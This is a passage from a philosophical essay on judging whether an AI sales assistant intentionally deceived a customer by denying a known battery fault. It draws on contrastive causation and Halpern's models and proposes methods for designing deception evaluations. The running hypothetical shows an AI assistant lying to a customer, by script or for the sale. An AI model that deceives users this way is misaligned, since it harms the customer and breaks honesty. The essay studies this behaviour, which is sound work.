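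For the assistant, this suggests asking whether it treated an admission as a reply it could send. If its reasoning reads "The record lists a fault, but the script says to deny it", the admission counts as an alternative, whatever the developer would prefer. Written reasoning can be misleading, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but it is about the assistant, and neither party to the dispute can change it by choosing a different set of alternatives.

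### Subjective models, objective equations

Halpern and Hitchcock let the modeller choose the variables but hold that the world determines the equations relating them. The developer and the customer can therefore find out by experiment how customers react to each reply, whether the software would have transmitted an admission, and what the assistant does when the prompt changes. If the alternative replies include an admission, the developer can't deny that it would have informed the customer.

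It is still open to argument whether the comparison should include the admission, and Halpern and Hitchcock offer some material for that argument. They count an institution's policies among the norms that affect which possibilities we consider, and they note that the terms of a contract serve as norms in contract law. The developer could appeal to these points, since the script is the shop's policy. The law of injuries often uses the standard of "the reasonable person" instead, and the customer could say that a reasonable seller who knew about the fault would have mentioned it. She seems to have the better case, because she never agreed to the script or knew about it, so it is a poor guide to what she was entitled to expect.

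They also propose a check against tailoring a model to a verdict. It uses a series of models, each with one more variable than the last. If the verdict keeps alternating, a lawyer can fairly object to an opponent who stops at the seventh model. If the verdict settles, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it does. We can run a similar check on the assistant by adding replies instead of variables. For an assistant that wants the sale, if the only alternative is the other scripted line, adding the truth changes the verdict. Then adding a refusal to discuss faults does not change it again.

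But a settled verdict can still be wrong. If any one alternative is enough to establish an intention, an accuser could keep adding replies until an absurd one produced the desired verdict. McDonald reports that few philosophers consider stability sufficient by itself, and that most think it should follow from another condition that we have independent reasons to accept.

### Lied rather than what?

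Contrastivists put the alternative into the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes versions that add a contrast to the effect, to the cause, or to both. With both, we can state the dispute like this:

- The denial, rather than an admission, caused her to buy the phone rather than leave it.
- The denial, rather than the other scripted line, caused her to buy the phone rather than leave it.

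The first claim is true and the second is false, and they don't contradict each other. Likewise, "it lied rather than admitted the fault" and "it lied rather than evaded the question" can both be true of the assistant but may have different explanations. In the earlier calculation, the false belief alone explained why the assistant preferred the lie to the truth, but its preference for the lie over a reply that told her nothing also depended on the value it placed on answering her.

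Contrasts also show why the question "did the denial make a difference?" may have no answer. According to Northcott's *Causation and contrast classes*, a causal claim is well defined only if all the alternatives in the contrast are related to the effect in the same way, or none of them is. "The denial rather than some other reply" fails this requirement, because an admission would have lost the sale and the other scripted line would have kept it. We have to name the other reply or group together replies that would have had the same effect on the sale. Hitchcock (2003) concludes more generally from puzzles about causation, in *Of Humean Bondage*, that it is a mistake to look for "the" causal relation between two events, since events can be connected in many ways.

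This makes the two sides' claims compatible, but a court or a regulator still has to decide which one to act on. Schaffer (2011) argues in *Contrastive Causation in the Law* that the law already makes this choice in liability cases. To show that a breach of duty caused the damage, we have to imagine the defendant acting lawfully instead, not just remove the breach. Schaffer contrasts the damage with the outcome in which the plaintiff came off better.

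Under Schaffer's rule, neither party in the phone case can choose the alternative. If sellers must disclose known faults, the lawful alternative is to admit the fault. If they must only avoid misleading buyers, refusing to answer is also lawful. In either case, the developer can't use the other scripted line, because it also misleads the buyer. But the rule is designed for deciding liability, and a lie can be deliberate even where no law forbids it, so lawful conduct can't be the general standard for judging intention.

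### The default, the expected reply and the cost of computing

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's reasons for using a small reference set help the developer less than he might hope. They suggest comparing an act with the default, and he could say that the default for this assistant is to recite the script. But the denial is part of the script, so the assistant followed that default when it made the denial. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the default can't be the only alternative in such a case, because a reference set can't contain the act being judged.

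He could appeal instead to what each party expected the assistant to do, but the shop expected a scripted line and the customer expected an honest answer, so this reason supports two different alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect the reference set to consist of acts appropriate from various viewpoints, such as the cheapest act and the one best for society, and they allow for others. That is a reason to include both parties' alternatives. They also concede that people may disagree about which model is right.

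Limited computation is a good reason not to list 10^250 strings, but it doesn't justify leaving the truth out of a list of four answers, because adding one more answer takes almost no extra computation. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's analysis, the time needed to check whether an act was intentional grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of acts, and they expect the same for intended outcomes if only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

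### A range that leaves the verdict open

The developer may be making a claim about the assistant's reasons, rather than claiming that an admission was impossible. He may mean that it denied the fault *because* the script told it to, and not to mislead anyone. We can compare two invented assistants to see which ranges of alternative replies we would need to consider to tell whether that is true.

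The first wants the sale and has the earlier values (10 for the false belief, 4 for answering and −1 for lying), so the denial is worth 13. The second gets 10 for following the script, 4 for answering, only 0.5 for the false belief and −1 for lying, so the denial is worth 13.5. The other scripted line has the same effects as the denial but carries a penalty of 2 for each of them. An admission answers the question and a refusal does nothing, both without penalty. A page of random characters does nothing and carries a penalty of 1.

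| Only alternative | Did the first assistant intend the false belief? | Did the second? |
|---|---|---|
| Other scripted line | No | No |
| Admission | Yes | No |
| Refusal | Yes | No |
| Random characters | Yes | Yes |

For the second assistant, an admission is worth 4. Guaranteeing the false belief raises that to only 4.5, while guaranteeing the reward for following the script raises it to 14, so the script was its reason. If the alternative is instead a reply of random characters, which is worth −1, all three benefits are needed to reach 13.5. The false belief then counts as intended, although the assistant hardly cared about it.

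Someone can get an acquittal by choosing the scripted line as the alternative, or a conviction by choosing the random characters. The objection is correct in both cases, because the two assistants receive the same verdict even though their reasons differ. If the list includes an honest reply, the verdict depends on the assistant. The developer should therefore want the admission included, because comparing the denial with the truth will support him if he is right about the script.

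We could test a real assistant by changing its script to "Answer questions about faults from the record" and leaving the commission in place. If the assistant then reports the fault, the old script probably explains the denial, and the complaint should go to whoever wrote that script. If it keeps denying the fault until we guarantee the sale, the script does little to excuse the denial.

### Reporting a verdict

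Researchers can limit their freedom to choose the alternatives by fixing the range before they see any replies. Many researchers in medicine and psychology publicly register their planned analyses for the same reason. A plan for the assistant would name the groups of replies, give instructions for sorting them, and include a group for replies that fit nowhere else. Some recent evaluations of AI models have some of these features. Jia's six reply codes included one for everything the others didn't cover, and Ren and colleagues' benchmark keeps evasions separate from lies. If an unexpected kind of reply turns up, such as an admission followed by a false reassurance, the researchers can add a group for it. They can then call the result exploratory, as Shkolnikov did with one comparison, and check it on fresh samples.

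A range of alternatives can be fixed early and still be a poor one. If a shop compares its assistant's scripted lie only with another scripted lie, it will acquit the assistant no matter when it drew up the list. Each exclusion therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on the verdict, such as "the software would not have sent it" or "the assistant had no information about the battery". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner broke this rule when they left out the philanthropist's second programme to get the right answer. That is a fair way to test a definition on a case where everyone accepts the answer, but it doesn't help when the answer is disputed.

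The range should also contain at least one reply that would not deceive the customer, or the researchers should explain why there was none. That reply needn't tell the whole truth. The refusal, for example, withholds information without deceiving. *The Point of No Return* meets this requirement by pairing a deceptive continuation with an honest one, and Shkolnikov meets it by pairing concealment with disclosure. Researchers could also test the range on two models trained for the purpose, one to make sales by any means and one to recite a script. If both models get the same verdict, the range doesn't help settle this dispute.

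It also helps to repeat the test with several ranges of replies. This can mean changing the options actually offered, as Lynch and colleagues did with their judges, who behaved differently once they could decline to answer. It can also mean changing only the list of replies used in the analysis. That can't affect what a model has already done, so critics can do it themselves if the researchers publish the full replies. The choice of range didn't decide the verdict if every defensible range gives the same one. If adding one reply reverses the verdict, both sides at least know which reply they have to argue about.

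The verdict should then state which alternative the reply was compared with. If an assistant wanted the sale, for example, a report might read: "It denied the fault rather than admit it because it wanted her to believe the battery was sound. That was not its reason for choosing this line of the script over the other, which would also have misled her." The developer would still have to answer the first sentence even if it accepted the second.
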